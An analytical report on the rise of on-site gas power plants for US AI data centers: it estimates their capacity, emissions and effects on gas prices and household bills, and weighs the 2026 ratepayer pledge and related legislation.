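xAI owned most of the 2 GW that AFP reported as online in August. Since then other plants have started up with little publicity, including a set of gas engines at a Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, that Cleanview found in satellite images.

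According to Thomas, operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Cleanview must therefore have had about 4 GW under construction in its June data, less than BloombergNEF had counted in March. The two firms probably define the start of construction differently, so comparing one firm's figure with the other's is a poor way to measure how fast companies are building.

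The proposed plants are much less certain to be built. Over half of the data center projects in GEM's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Martos said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals had a real chance.

In Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026), Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, says that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation. He expects 20 to 25% this time because so many depend on data centers that may not be built. His forecast covers all 378 GW of gas plants that GEM lists as in development in the US, including those for ordinary utility customers. If the same share of the 189 GW planned for data centers goes ahead, developers would build roughly 38 to 47 GW.

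The share could be higher for Cleanview's narrower list. Developers already have 20.7 GW of the 115 GW (18%) running or under construction, so about 2 GW more would bring the share to 20%. In February, Cleanview found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects it tracked, though developers with such deals can still cancel.

Forecasts of electricity demand suggest that much of the pipeline is speculative. BloombergNEF expects all US data centers to draw an average of up to 120 GW by 2035, about five times the current level (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026, *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US*). If the 165 GW of planned on-site plants had about the same proportion of spare turbines as GW Ranch and Kilby, they could reliably supply 110 to 125 GW. Building all of them would make sense only if nearly every data center, including those now on the grid, ran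 on its own gas plant.

### From gigawatts to tons

An estimate of a plant's yearly emissions needs four numbers:

annual emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × emissions per megawatt-hour

AFP reported that Cleanview's 97 GW would "easily top" 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year even on very conservative assumptions. It did not list them, but a capacity factor of 60% and a rate of 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, about what a combined-cycle plant emits, give nearly the same answer:

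97,000 MW × 8,760 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 204 million metric tons

Day and Chediak estimated that BloombergNEF's 126 GW of gas plants would emit 318 million metric tons a year, also at a capacity factor of 60%. The plants would then generate 662 TWh a year, which implies an emission rate of 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour. They based their rate on a single-cycle turbine, which is less efficient than a combined-cycle plant.

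EIP's figure of 662 million is more than twice as large, partly because it is in short tons; it equals about 600 million metric tons. At full output all year, 143 GW would generate 1,253 TWh, so EIP's total works out to 0.53 short tons, or 0.48 metric tons, per megawatt-hour.

That is the same rate as in the Bloomberg analysis. Almost all of the remaining difference comes from the hours of operation, since EIP's plants would emit 360 million metric tons if they ran at 60%. The other 42 million tons of the gap come from the larger total capacity of the plants on EIP's list.

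The table gives the estimates in metric tons and compares them with the 1,485 million tons that the US power industry emitted in 2025.

| Estimate | Capacity | Capacity factor | Tons per megawatt-hour | Emissions per year | Compared with the 2025 power industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, with Cleanview data | 97 GW | 60% (assumed here) | 0.40 (assumed here) | 204 million | 14% |
| Day and Chediak | 126 GW | 60% | 0.48 | 318 million | 21% |
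| Day and Chediak, full output | 126 GW | 100% | 0.48 | 530 million | 36% |
| Bird and colleagues | 143 GW | 100% | 0.48 | 600 million | 40% |

Assuming that every turbine runs at full output is right for a permit, but it overestimates likely generation because off-grid campuses have spare turbines. GW Ranch's turbines would average about 65% of their capacity even if the campus delivered its full 5 GW, so 60% is a reasonable assumption for a finished campus but too high for one that is still adding computers.

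The same caution applies to other permit-based totals. Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* (2026) reports WIRED's finding that gas projects for 11 campuses could emit more than 129 million tons a year.

The emissions rate is less certain, because EIP had no permit application for 43 of its 74 projects and estimated their emissions from the type of equipment. It used 0.43 short tons per megawatt-hour for combined-cycle plants, 0.49 for engines and 0.66 for simple-cycle (also called single-cycle) turbines. It assumed simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had announced a different type. For Portsmouth, that assumption gives 53 million short tons a year. If SB Energy installs combined-cycle plants instead, the same calculation gives about 35 million.

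The equipment planned for off-grid plants suggests that EIP's default is reasonable for them. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather 2026) summarizes Cleanview's equipment data, which covers only about 30% of planned capacity. Simple-cycle turbines make up around 46% of the capacity covered, engines 34%, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, 14%. Combined-cycle plants make up almost none. GEM finds a lower share for engines and simple-cycle turbines, nearly half of the capacity planned for data centers, perhaps because its broader definition includes more large, conventional plants. If all 126 GW in the Bloomberg analysis emitted at EIP's rate for simple-cycle turbines, the total would rise from 318 million to about 397 million metric tons.

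The estimates above assume that developers build everything. Running at 60% of capacity and emitting 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour, the 20.7 GW that Cleanview lists as operating or under construction would emit about 52 million metric tons a year, equal to 3.5% of the power industry's 2025 emissions. If developers complete a quarter of GEM's 189 GW, those plants would emit about 119 million tons, or 8%. These two figures are more useful guides to the next several years than the estimates that assume everything is built. Even the smaller one exceeds the combined permit limits of GW Ranch and Kilby.

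The effects could be much greater in some states. The seven Pennsylvania plants on EIP's list could emit about 68 million short tons a year, which would raise the state's emissions 24% above their 2022 level, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Most of these plants had no permit applications when EIP made the list.

### What the grid would have emitted

The figures so far are gross emissions, meaning everything that comes out of the plants' exhaust stacks. A data center connected to the grid would also cause emissions, because other plants would generate its electricity. Net emissions are gross emissions minus those grid emissions.

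BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, estimates that the 165 GW of on-site gas plants announced in the United States would emit 345 million metric tons a year by 2035 if all were built. Supplying the same data centers from the grid would emit 193 million tons, so the net increase would be 152 million, or about 10% of the power industry's 2025 emissions. The 345 million figure is only slightly higher than the Bloomberg estimate from August, even though the announced capacity has grown by almost a third since then. At 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour, emissions of 345 million tons imply that the plants would run at about 50% of capacity.

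According to BloombergNEF's figures, on-site plants emit 79% more than the grid would. Hausfather reaches a similar result with a different method, comparing the emissions of each type of equipment with the average for electricity in ERCOT, PJM and the whole country. He includes the methane that leaks from wells, pipelines and engines. Engines emit about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour and simple-cycle turbines about 705, which is 63 to 80% more than the grid averages. Without methane, they emit 31 to 63% more.

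In six of the seven data center regions Hausfather examined, on-site gas engines and turbines emit 36 to 95% more than the local grid. The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal still supplies nearly 60% of the electricity and an on-site gas plant is about as clean as the local grid average.

An average can be misleading because a new data center does not make an existing reactor or wind farm produce more. The extra electricity has to come from plants that can raise their output, or from new ones. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, models a baseline in which data centers use 10% of the country's electricity in 2030 and a case in which they grow faster and use 14%. Developers cannot build many additional plants by then, so in the model existing gas and coal plants meet 55 to 85% of the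 extra demand by running for more hours.

A grid connection may therefore save little carbon at first. The table compares hypothetical power mixes for data centers that use 100 TWh a year. It assumes emissions of 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour for on-site gas, 0.45 for existing gas plants on the grid, 0.4 for new ones and 1.0 for coal. The first mix is in line with Rhodium's finding for 2030.

| What supplies the extra 100 TWh on the grid | Grid emissions | On-site gas emissions | Net increase from going off-grid |
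|---|---|---|---|
| 50% existing gas, 20% coal, 30% new solar | 42.5 million tons | 48 million tons | 5.5 million tons |
| 75% new gas, 25% new solar | 30 million tons | 48 million tons | 18 million tons |
| 25% new gas, 75% new solar | 10 million tons | 48 million tons | 38 million tons |

An off-grid plant's effect on the climate therefore depends heavily on how long it runs. A plant that opens in 2028 and shuts down when the grid connection arrives in 2032 might add little to total emissions. If it keeps running, the data center it powers won't benefit from the solar farms that join the grid afterward. BloombergNEF warns that owners may have good economic reasons to keep these plants running, since they have already paid for them.

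Off-grid plants look worse if the alternative is opening the data center later. Developers choose these plants because the grid cannot supply the data center for years. If the data center would otherwise have opened three years later, nearly all of the plant's gross emissions during those three years are also net emissions. The company might instead have opened the data center in another country, where it would have caused a different amount of emissions. A national estimate cannot determine which of these would have happened at each site.

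### Mostly solar or mostly gas

After 2030, developers have time to build, and Rhodium's results depend on which power source is cheapest. In its low-emissions scenario, clean power quickly gets cheaper and fossil fuels are relatively expensive, so faster data center growth more than doubles the solar capacity added between 2031 and 2035. In the high-emissions scenario, gas is very cheap and clean power stays expensive, so most of the growth leads to new gas plants. Rhodium modeled all the scenarios under the policies in force at the time.

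The table gives Rhodium's projections of total power sector emissions in 2035, in million metric tons.

| Scenario | Baseline growth | Faster data center growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap clean power, expensive fossil fuels | 1,024 | 1,085 | 6% |
| Expensive clean power, cheap fossil fuels | 1,160 | 1,308 | 13% |

Data center growth raises emissions by 61 million tons in one scenario and 148 million in the other. In both, the power sector still emits less in 2035 than the 1,389 million tons it emitted in 2024. Emissions depend about as much on the scenario as on data center growth. They are lower with faster data center growth and cheap clean power than with baseline growth and cheap gas.

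Rhodium notes that technology companies' own clean energy contracts could make the increase smaller than it estimates. It also says its model assumes normal conditions for developers, although trade disputes and the administration's efforts to slow wind and solar have made conditions worse than normal. Accounting for those conditions would probably raise the estimates.

Kaufman and colleagues report that BloombergNEF expects a record 89 GW of new clean energy in 2026 and even more in 2027, partly because developers are hurrying to qualify for expiring tax credits. BloombergNEF also expects 67.8 GW of new gas plants through 2030 and only 14.3 GW of closures. The clean additions are larger even after adjusting for solar's lower capacity factor, but much of that rush will end when the credits expire.

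A grid connection also doesn't guarantee cleaner power. In August, PJM accepted proposals for 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW, and gas plants made up nearly half of that capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Kevin Kircher, an energy modeler at Purdue University, calculated that building all of them would raise the fossil share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%. For one Meta data center in Louisiana, the local utility increased the number of gas plants it planned from three to ten. According to BloombergNEF, most American rules that ask data centers to bring their own generation set no environmental conditions, so a company can comply by paying for a new gas plant on the grid.

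### Gas prices and household bills

Jeffrey Rissman and Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation, a research group that favors clean energy, argue that off-grid gas plants can raise household electricity bills, which the pledge is meant to protect. Their argument, in a June 2026 article for Utility Dive, is based on 100 GW of planned on-site gas, equal to 18% of the capacity of all existing American gas plants. They argue that data centers with their own plants would compete with homes and utilities for gas, raising its price. Gas generates 43% of the country's electricity and sets the wholesale price in most hours, so households would pay more for electricity as well as heating.

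Rissman and Gimon also argue that leaving the grid removes a safeguard. State regulators can set a grid-connected data center's rates high enough to cover its full costs, or even to help modernize the grid, but they do not control the private contract under which an off-grid campus buys gas.

By a rough calculation, 100 GW of gas plants would burn about 12.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day, assuming a capacity factor of 60% and emissions of 0.48 tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The United States produces somewhat more than 100 billion cubic feet a day. The plants already running or under construction would burn about 2.6 billion, which producers could supply much more easily.

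If the extra demand raised the price of gas by $1 per million Btu, a gas plant on the grid that burns 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour would have to charge $7 more per megawatt-hour. An average household uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so its electricity would cost up to $74 more a year if gas set the price in every hour. In a state where the utility owns its plants and passes on only its actual fuel costs, the increase would be closer to $32 if the utility got 43% of its power from gas. A home that also burned 60 million Btu of gas a year for heating and cooking would pay another $60.

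In *Electricity Isn't the Only Thing Getting More Expensive Because of AI* (Heatmap News, 2026), Sonia Aggarwal and Jamie Van Nostrand cite a rough estimate that ordinary customers could pay more than $23 billion extra for gas and electricity by 2030. Split equally among about 130 million households, that would be about $180 each, though businesses would pay part of it. The estimate assumes that the data center boom expands the national fleet of gas plants by a third, which is far more than developers are likely to finish by 2030.

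Aggarwal and Van Nostrand also point out that families pay 16% more for gas than they did two years ago. Off-grid data centers can explain very little of that increase, because the 4.9 GW now operating would burn about 0.6 billion cubic feet a day, well under 1% of national production. Rhodium Group lists liquefied natural gas exports and armed conflicts among the threats to cheap domestic gas.

The best reply to Energy Innovation is that connecting the same data centers to the grid would also use a lot of gas. In the first row of the hypothetical table above, gas plants supply half of the extra 100 TWh and would burn nearly half as much gas as the on-site plants. Data center growth causes that part of the price increase, wherever the power plants are. Grid-connected data centers would also add to demand for power lines and scarce capacity, which off-grid campuses mostly avoid. Where the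 resulting costs are high and regulators allow them to be passed on to households, as in PJM, an off-grid plant could still be cheaper for other customers.

Several studies find that data centers have done little to raise electricity rates so far. The Institute for Energy Research (2026) found no statistically significant link between a state's concentration of data centers and faster rate increases. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes recent increases to many causes, including gas prices, spending on local wires, storm repairs and inflation. EPRI's modeling, described in Axios' *Future of Energy*, suggests that data center growth lowered average residential rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024.

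These findings are good evidence against the claim that data centers caused the recent rise in bills, but weaker evidence against Rissman and Gimon's argument. A comparison between states would miss most of an increase in the national gas price, because the increase affects states with and without data centers. EPRI's result covers years when nearly all data centers bought grid power and so helped pay for the existing wires and plants. According to research by the consulting firm E3, described by Duke University, a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can reduce everyone else's rates. An off-grid campus pays nothing toward the grid, so households don't get that benefit.

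The size of the effect is uncertain. Rhodium projects that faster data center growth would raise residential electricity rates by about 2% in 2035, compared with a baseline that already includes considerable growth. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* reports a study that found much larger increases of 6 to 29% nationally by 2030, with gas supplying most of the new demand. Neither estimate isolates the effect of going off-grid.

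Gas supply could tighten before either date. BloombergNEF expects American gas production to swing from surplus to deficit as soon as 2028, according to Kaufman and colleagues. Higher prices would encourage more drilling and make solar and wind more competitive on the grid. In the meantime, they could lead utilities to burn more coal, as happened in 2025.

Rhodium says the pledge could soften price increases if companies pay for new supply and grid upgrades. But the pledge covers the costs of electricity service and doesn't mention gas customers, so Aggarwal and Van Nostrand want a similar promise for them. That promise would be harder to write, because although a utility can calculate the cost of a power line built for one data center and bill the company, nobody can identify how much of a household's gas price is due to a plant in Pecos County.

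## What the pledge changed and what was already under way

Most of the gas, nuclear and renewable projects behind AI data centers began before the companies signed the pledge on 4 March 2026. A project's start date doesn't show whether the pledge influenced it, because a company can join long after the developer announces the project. The table therefore gives one date for the plant and another for the company that will use its power. The last column gives whichever of the pledge's three verbs fits best, and uses "build" only if the company runs the plant itself.

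| Company and project | Supply | Grid connection | Plant first announced | Company committed | First power | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, GW Ranch, Texas | Gas, 7.65 GW | None at opening | August 2025 | Confirmed August 2026 | First half of 2027 | Buy |
| Microsoft, Kilby, Texas | Gas, 2.67 GW | None at opening | November 2025 | June 2026 | 2028 | Buy |
| xAI, Southaven, Mississippi | Gas, about 1.8 GW | Too little grid power in time | July 2025 | July 2025 | 2025 | Build |
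| Google, Wilbarger County, Texas | Wind and solar, 1.5 GW | Shared with the wind and solar farms | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2027 | Bring |
| Google, Goodnight gas plant, Texas | Gas, 0.9 GW | None for two buildings | January 2026 | No contract as of April 2026 | Unclear | Buy, if Google signs |
| SoftBank, Portsmouth, Ohio | Gas, about 10.2 GW | PJM | March 2026, after the signing | March 2026, after the signing | About 2029 or later | Bring |
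| Microsoft, Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Nuclear restart, 0.8 GW | PJM | September 2024 | September 2024 | 2027 | Buy |
| Meta, Vistra uprates, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Nuclear, 0.4 GW | PJM | January 2026 | January 2026 | By the early 2030s | Buy |
| Google, Kairos reactors, Tennessee | Nuclear, 0.5 GW | Tennessee Valley Authority, for the first unit | 2024 | 2024 | 2030 | Bring |

Eight of the nine plants were publicly known before the signing. The exception is Portsmouth, and the government had already announced part of that deal under its trade agreement with Japan. But Amazon, Microsoft and SoftBank confirmed their gas projects after the signing, so the pledge could have influenced those three decisions, although Amazon may have decided months before it confirmed its project.

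### Did companies start supplying themselves?

If the pledge moved companies toward supplying their own power, private power plants should have been rare before March 2026 and common afterward, and signatories should have changed their plans more than other companies did.

Private power plants were already common before the pledge. In February, Cleanview counted 46 data centers planning their own power, and developers had announced 90% of them in 2025. Thirteen days after the signing, Owens and Bazilian (2026) wrote in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks* that industry disclosures suggested a meaningful share of new data center capacity would be partly or fully self-supplied by 2030.

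Global Energy Monitor's count of planned gas plants meant mainly for data centers rose from 97 GW at the end of 2025 to 189 GW about six months later. If developers announced the extra 92 GW at a steady pace, about 61 GW came after the pledge was signed. Even if the pledge caused all of that, it would account for only about a third of the 189 GW. Its share is probably much smaller, since plans were already growing quickly before the signing.

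Anthropic did not sign the pledge in March, but between June and October it became one of the largest buyers of behind-the-meter gas power. A company could therefore turn to this kind of power without signing. Anthropic is only a rough comparison for the signatories, though, because it had made a similar promise of its own in February.

The pledge's text also gives companies little reason to leave the grid, because it accepts "bring" and "buy" as readily as "build".

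### Did they turn to gas?

If the pledge caused a shift toward gas, companies that used to buy wind and solar power would have switched to gas after March, and there would be fewer new clean projects. All three commitments made after the signing are for gas, which fits this pattern.

Earlier deals weaken the case that the pledge pushed companies toward gas. Google, which made the clearest switch, agreed to buy power from a gas plant in October 2025, five months before the signing. Chevron had spent months negotiating with possible customers for Kilby before its exclusive talks with Microsoft became public on 1 April. Google also kept buying clean power after the signing, including from the 2.5 GW Steel River project it announced in July.

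Environmental groups worried from the start that the pledge would speed up gas construction, because it sets no conditions on fuel. Latitude Media reported on their reaction in March, when the Sierra Club's tracker already showed planned gas plants equal to nearly 50% of those then operating. Plans on that scale already existed on the day of the signing, so the pledge can't have caused them.

The pledge's demand for "additive" supply could still push companies toward new gas plants. Amazon's plans in northwest Louisiana are a good test. In March 2026 the company announced two campuses there costing more than $12 billion. According to the National Taxpayers Union paper *America's Grid Gamble*, the local utility says the capacity in its current plan is enough to serve the campuses at first.

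If Amazon relies on that capacity and adds nothing, it will have followed its old practice despite signing the pledge. It could add supply later and still claim to comply, because the pledge has no deadline. So far, the requirement to add supply doesn't seem to have forced anyone to build a new gas plant there.

### Did they turn to nuclear power?

If the pledge moved companies toward nuclear power, they should have signed for new reactors, restarts or uprates after March.

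The main nuclear deals all came before the pledge, and the Carnegie survey in June included no reactor order that resulted from it, though one could still appear. The test reactors that started by 4 July did so more because of Trump's earlier deadline and the Energy Department's program than because of the pledge.

Some decisions made since March could make later reactor deals harder. Microsoft's contract at Kilby covers about 2 GW of demand with gas until roughly 2048. Microsoft could buy nuclear power for other campuses, but reactor developers have lost a large potential customer in West Texas.

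### What explains the choices better

Slow interconnection is the best explanation for why companies are supplying their own power. It was already a problem in 2025, when companies announced most of the private plants. It also explains why companies going off the grid have prepared to join it later, which they would have less reason to do if they simply preferred independence. Amazon says it designed its campus to move to grid service, and Chevron's partner has bought the equipment to connect Kilby.

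Google's choice at Wilbarger supports the same explanation. Google could share a grid connection that AES had spent years obtaining, and it chose wind and solar, with the grid supplying the rest. But Google also has stricter climate goals than some of its competitors, so the connection may not be the only reason.

Companies want their own plants because the queue for grid connections is long, but they choose gas for other reasons. In West Texas, developers chose it because local gas was cheap and they had reserved turbines in advance. xAI used small, inefficient turbines in Southaven because it could get them running quickly. If turbines remain scarce, equipment costs could eventually make gas less attractive, especially to developers who haven't ordered turbines.

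Federal policy has had a more mixed effect. Developers have rushed to build wind and solar projects before tax credits expire, so the push toward gas should strengthen once that rush ends. Federal loans and faster licensing have helped nuclear power, but they can't make a new reactor ready by 2028.

State law mostly influences where companies build and who may own the power plant. New Hampshire passed a one-page law in 2025 that exempts electricity suppliers from utility regulation as long as they stay physically disconnected from the grid. NTU's paper lists similar legislation advancing in Illinois, Maryland and Colorado, and a Louisiana bill introduced in 2026. These measures make it easier for companies to supply their own power, whatever the fuel. But Ohio's permitting decisions have made gas plants easier to build than renewable ones in some places.

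### A press event or a common standard

Many analysts thought the pledge changed little. Nick Zenkin of Latitude Intelligence, the research arm of Latitude Media, said that without binding contracts or tariff language it was "basically a big press event". He noted that many utilities already had separate rates and minimum bills for large customers. Google said that signing affirmed a "long-held commitment" and cited its December deal to acquire the development arm of Intersect Power, a clean energy company.

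Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, called the companies' earlier promises to pay their way meaningless, because data centers had been doing so "from day one". His view is too generous to the industry, because a data center can pay its whole electricity bill and still raise everyone else's by pushing up the market price.

In Chicago, the standard supply rate for households rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, adding $100 to $200 a year to most customers' bills, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP). The local utility attributed the increase mainly to PJM's capacity auction, and PJM's market monitor linked much of the auction's price increase to current and expected data centers. RAP also blames slow permitting, long queues and rushed changes to PJM's rules.

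Energy experts doubted that the pledge would prevent all such increases (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*). At the signing, Trump said the companies needed "some PR help" with communities that were blocking data centers.

That help could matter, even if it doesn't change a company's costs. New Orleans had imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers in January, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide one in April. A company facing such opposition can now point to a promise the president has endorsed. The promise is especially useful for defending an off-grid gas plant, because the company can say households won't pay for it. Opposition was still high in late August, when 65% of respondents to a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey opposed an AI data center in their community. It might have been even higher without the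 pledge, but a single survey can't show that.

RAP views the pledge more favorably, calling it a "constructive signpost" for people negotiating rates and rules. Since March, a state regulator who wants a data center to pay for a new plant can quote the company's own commitment instead of having to justify the principle. The Energy Department used the pledge's "build, bring, or buy" language in its October filing on PJM, and the House based parts of a bill on the pledge. The pledge may therefore have done more to change arguments about who pays than decisions about what to build.

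### How the promise could gain force

Zenkin said that FERC has no authority to enforce the commitments, and that nothing in the pledge requires state regulators to adopt them. The pledge's scope is also disputed. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggested that it could mean restoring households to where they would be without the data center boom, or it could exempt existing data centers. The difference is large because data centers already used the equivalent of 20 to 22 GW of constant power in 2024.

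The table compares ways to turn the promise into an obligation.

| Instrument | What it can enforce | What it requires about the source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Payments to the utility, under state approval | Usually nothing; the utility and regulator choose, unless the tariff offers dedicated plants |
| Private power contract | Delivery and payment between the two parties | Often a named plant, and so a fuel |
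| House bill | States must consider a rule that makes data centers pay | Nothing |
| New permitting law, as introduced | Higher transmission charges for data centers | Nothing |

#### Tariffs and contracts

A large-load tariff is a standard set of terms for very large customers. It can require a minimum payment, a long contract, collateral and a fee for leaving early. Once a state commission approves it, the utility has to apply it, which makes it much stronger than a voluntary pledge.

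The length of the contract can affect which energy source a utility chooses, even if the tariff doesn't mention one. Suppose a utility builds a $1.5 billion gas plant for a data center and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data center leaves after a 15-year contract, $750 million is still unpaid, and the utility may try to recover it from its other customers. A battery that lasts 15 years would leave nothing unpaid. A reactor would leave much more than the gas plant, so a regulator trying to protect households might insist on a longer contract or reject the reactor.

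How well a tariff protects customers also depends on its terms. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026), David Pomerantz, who writes for the newsletter Utility Watch, gives the example of Alabama Power. The company redacted the key terms of its data center contracts and proposed that new contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators reject them. Nobody outside the process could check whether such a contract covers its costs.

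Tariffs are spreading anyway. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes them as one of several measures for screening out speculative projects, though public opposition and the way utilities make money complicate that effort. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it can profit from a new plant even if the demand forecast used to justify it was too high.

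Private contracts are more specific about energy. Google's contract at Wilbarger supports wind and solar for twenty years, and Microsoft's at Kilby supports gas for the same period. But the parties can agree to change these contracts, and only they can enforce them, so a household has no right to demand that Google buy more solar power.

FERC can improve the rules for grids that cross state lines. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes for large customers or justify their existing rules. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM left out the cost of upgrading the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission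 costs*).

#### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026. Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida sponsored it. The bill would create a federal standard under which large data centers pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. States would have to consider the standard but could decline to adopt it (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

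The bill has no provisions on fuel, so a state that adopted the standard could let a utility meet the demand with gas, solar or nuclear power, as long as the data center paid.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52–0 after narrowing the definition of a large customer to data centers. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that the change satisfied steelmakers, who had feared that a definition based on electricity demand would cover them too. Davidson (2026) reports in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that the data center industry objected to late changes.

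Critics thought the House bill was too weak. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, called it "basically a voluntary structure" and has his own bill that would require large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Former FERC commissioner Allison Clements thought the House bill usefully showed bipartisan support but would have a limited direct effect. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" the spread of state tariffs (Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

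A Senate Democrat blocked quick passage of the bill the day after the House vote. On 30 September it failed to get the 60 votes it needed to advance, with 57 senators, including only four Democrats, in favor and 43 against (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy*). Democrats dismissed it as political messaging before the midterm elections. The bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the Senate revives it first.

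#### The permitting law

On 3 December, Trump signed another law that affects data centers, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). According to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), it speeds up approvals for both renewable and fossil fuel projects, and unions and the clean energy industry supported it. Environmental and tribal groups opposed it.

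As introduced, the bill would also have made utilities charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. The bill also offered states an optional "Ratepayer Protection Floor" with further safeguards. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the version the Senate passed in November still contained provisions that could affect utility negotiations and behind-the-meter power.

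According to an unsigned draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), the Senate has passed a separate bill, S. 5854, that would exempt data centers from some of the ratepayer protections. This is weak evidence, and the letter's account could be incomplete.

Higher transmission charges could give data centers a reason to leave the grid, but the incentive is probably small. An extra $5 per megawatt-hour would cost a campus drawing a constant 1 GW about $44 million a year, while a year's delay could cost it billions in revenue. If the law's faster permits shorten the wait for a connection, they should keep more data centers on the grid than the charges drive away.

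### Should data centers stay on the grid?

Pomerantz thinks off-grid data centers are a bad solution, though he accepts that utilities and grid operators are too slow and that companies will leave if this continues. He argues that governments should therefore offer faster grid access to data centers that pay fairly and run in ways that benefit other customers, such as flexible demand, which means using less grid power when supply is tight. He expects utilities to resist this at least as strongly as developers will.

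Supporters of private power would rather let companies leave the public grid. In the NTU paper, Melissa Landry of the Pelican Institute, a free-market group in Louisiana, argues for "consumer-regulated electricity". Private suppliers, exempt from utility regulation, would serve large customers over networks not connected to the public grid. If a project failed, its investors and customers would bear the loss. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute says this would let companies move quickly "at no risk to the grid and no cost to ratepayers".

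#### Reliability

Fisher is right that an isolated campus can't cause a blackout on the public grid by drawing too much power, but it also can't help prevent one, because its spare turbines aren't connected to that grid.

Plants need fewer spare turbines if they share them. In the earlier estimate for GW Ranch, a plant with 35 turbines that each work 90% of the time could reliably supply the output of 24, so two separate plants could supply the output of 48. If a line joined them, the same 70 turbines could supply the output of 52 with the same reliability, a gain of nearly 900 MW. This is a good argument for staying on the grid, but it also supports Landry's plan, which would let several customers share a private network.

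Flexible demand is harder to assess. Suppose a 1 GW data center agrees to stop using grid power for up to 100 hours a year, so that PJM doesn't have to secure capacity for it. At the current price cap, that would save about $111 million a year. If the data center shut down its computers for all 100 hours, it would lose about $114 million, or 1.1% of its annual revenue, assuming it earns $10 million per megawatt a year. The company gains much more from connecting years earlier than from the capacity saving, and it could avoid most of the lost revenue by using batteries or generators.

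Texas already offers something close to this bargain with its 30-minute shutdown rule at Goodnight. The developer's objections suggest that a workable deal may need more notice or enough on-site backup power.

#### Cost

The NTU paper claims that private networks expose existing customers to "zero added risk". This is fair for the cost of power plants and lines, but it leaves out the price of gas, which a large off-grid campus can help push up for everyone. It also leaves out what a grid-connected data center could contribute.

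Suppose a utility sells 50 TWh a year, and a new data center adds $500 million to its annual costs. If the data center pays $600 million, the extra $100 million could cut other customers' rates by $2 per megawatt-hour, or about $21 a year for an average household. If it pays only $400 million, that household could pay $21 more. Pomerantz's plan depends on regulators getting data centers to pay more than the costs they add. If regulators can't do that, for example because a contract's terms are secret, customers may be better off if the data center leaves.

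Private supply also has drawbacks for the company. Landry concedes that a plant serving one site loses the savings of shared infrastructure and takes money and attention away from the main business. Amazon and Microsoft apparently accept these drawbacks in order to start earlier. Their campuses may join the grid later, though, and customers would then again need protection from the costs of connecting them.

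#### Emissions

Pomerantz points out that an off-grid gas campus runs on gas all the time unless it adds a lot of renewable power, while gas supplies about 40% of US grid electricity. Rhodium's modeling suggests that this comparison overstates the benefit of connecting to the grid before 2030, though the benefit should grow as developers add cleaner plants.

Flexible demand would do little to change a data center's emissions. A data center that avoids the grid for 100 hours a year still uses it nearly 99% of the time, so its emissions depend mostly on the plants running during those other hours. If it replaces grid power with diesel generators, its emissions during the 100 hours could rise.

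Private networks could run on small modular reactors, which Landry includes among the options, or on solar panels with batteries instead of gas. But her plan leaves the choice to the supplier and its customers, and those in the greatest hurry have mostly chosen gas. Pomerantz's plan doesn't guarantee clean power either. If faster connections let more data centers open before cleaner plants are ready, total emissions could rise for several years, even though each data center would emit less than it would with its own gas turbines.
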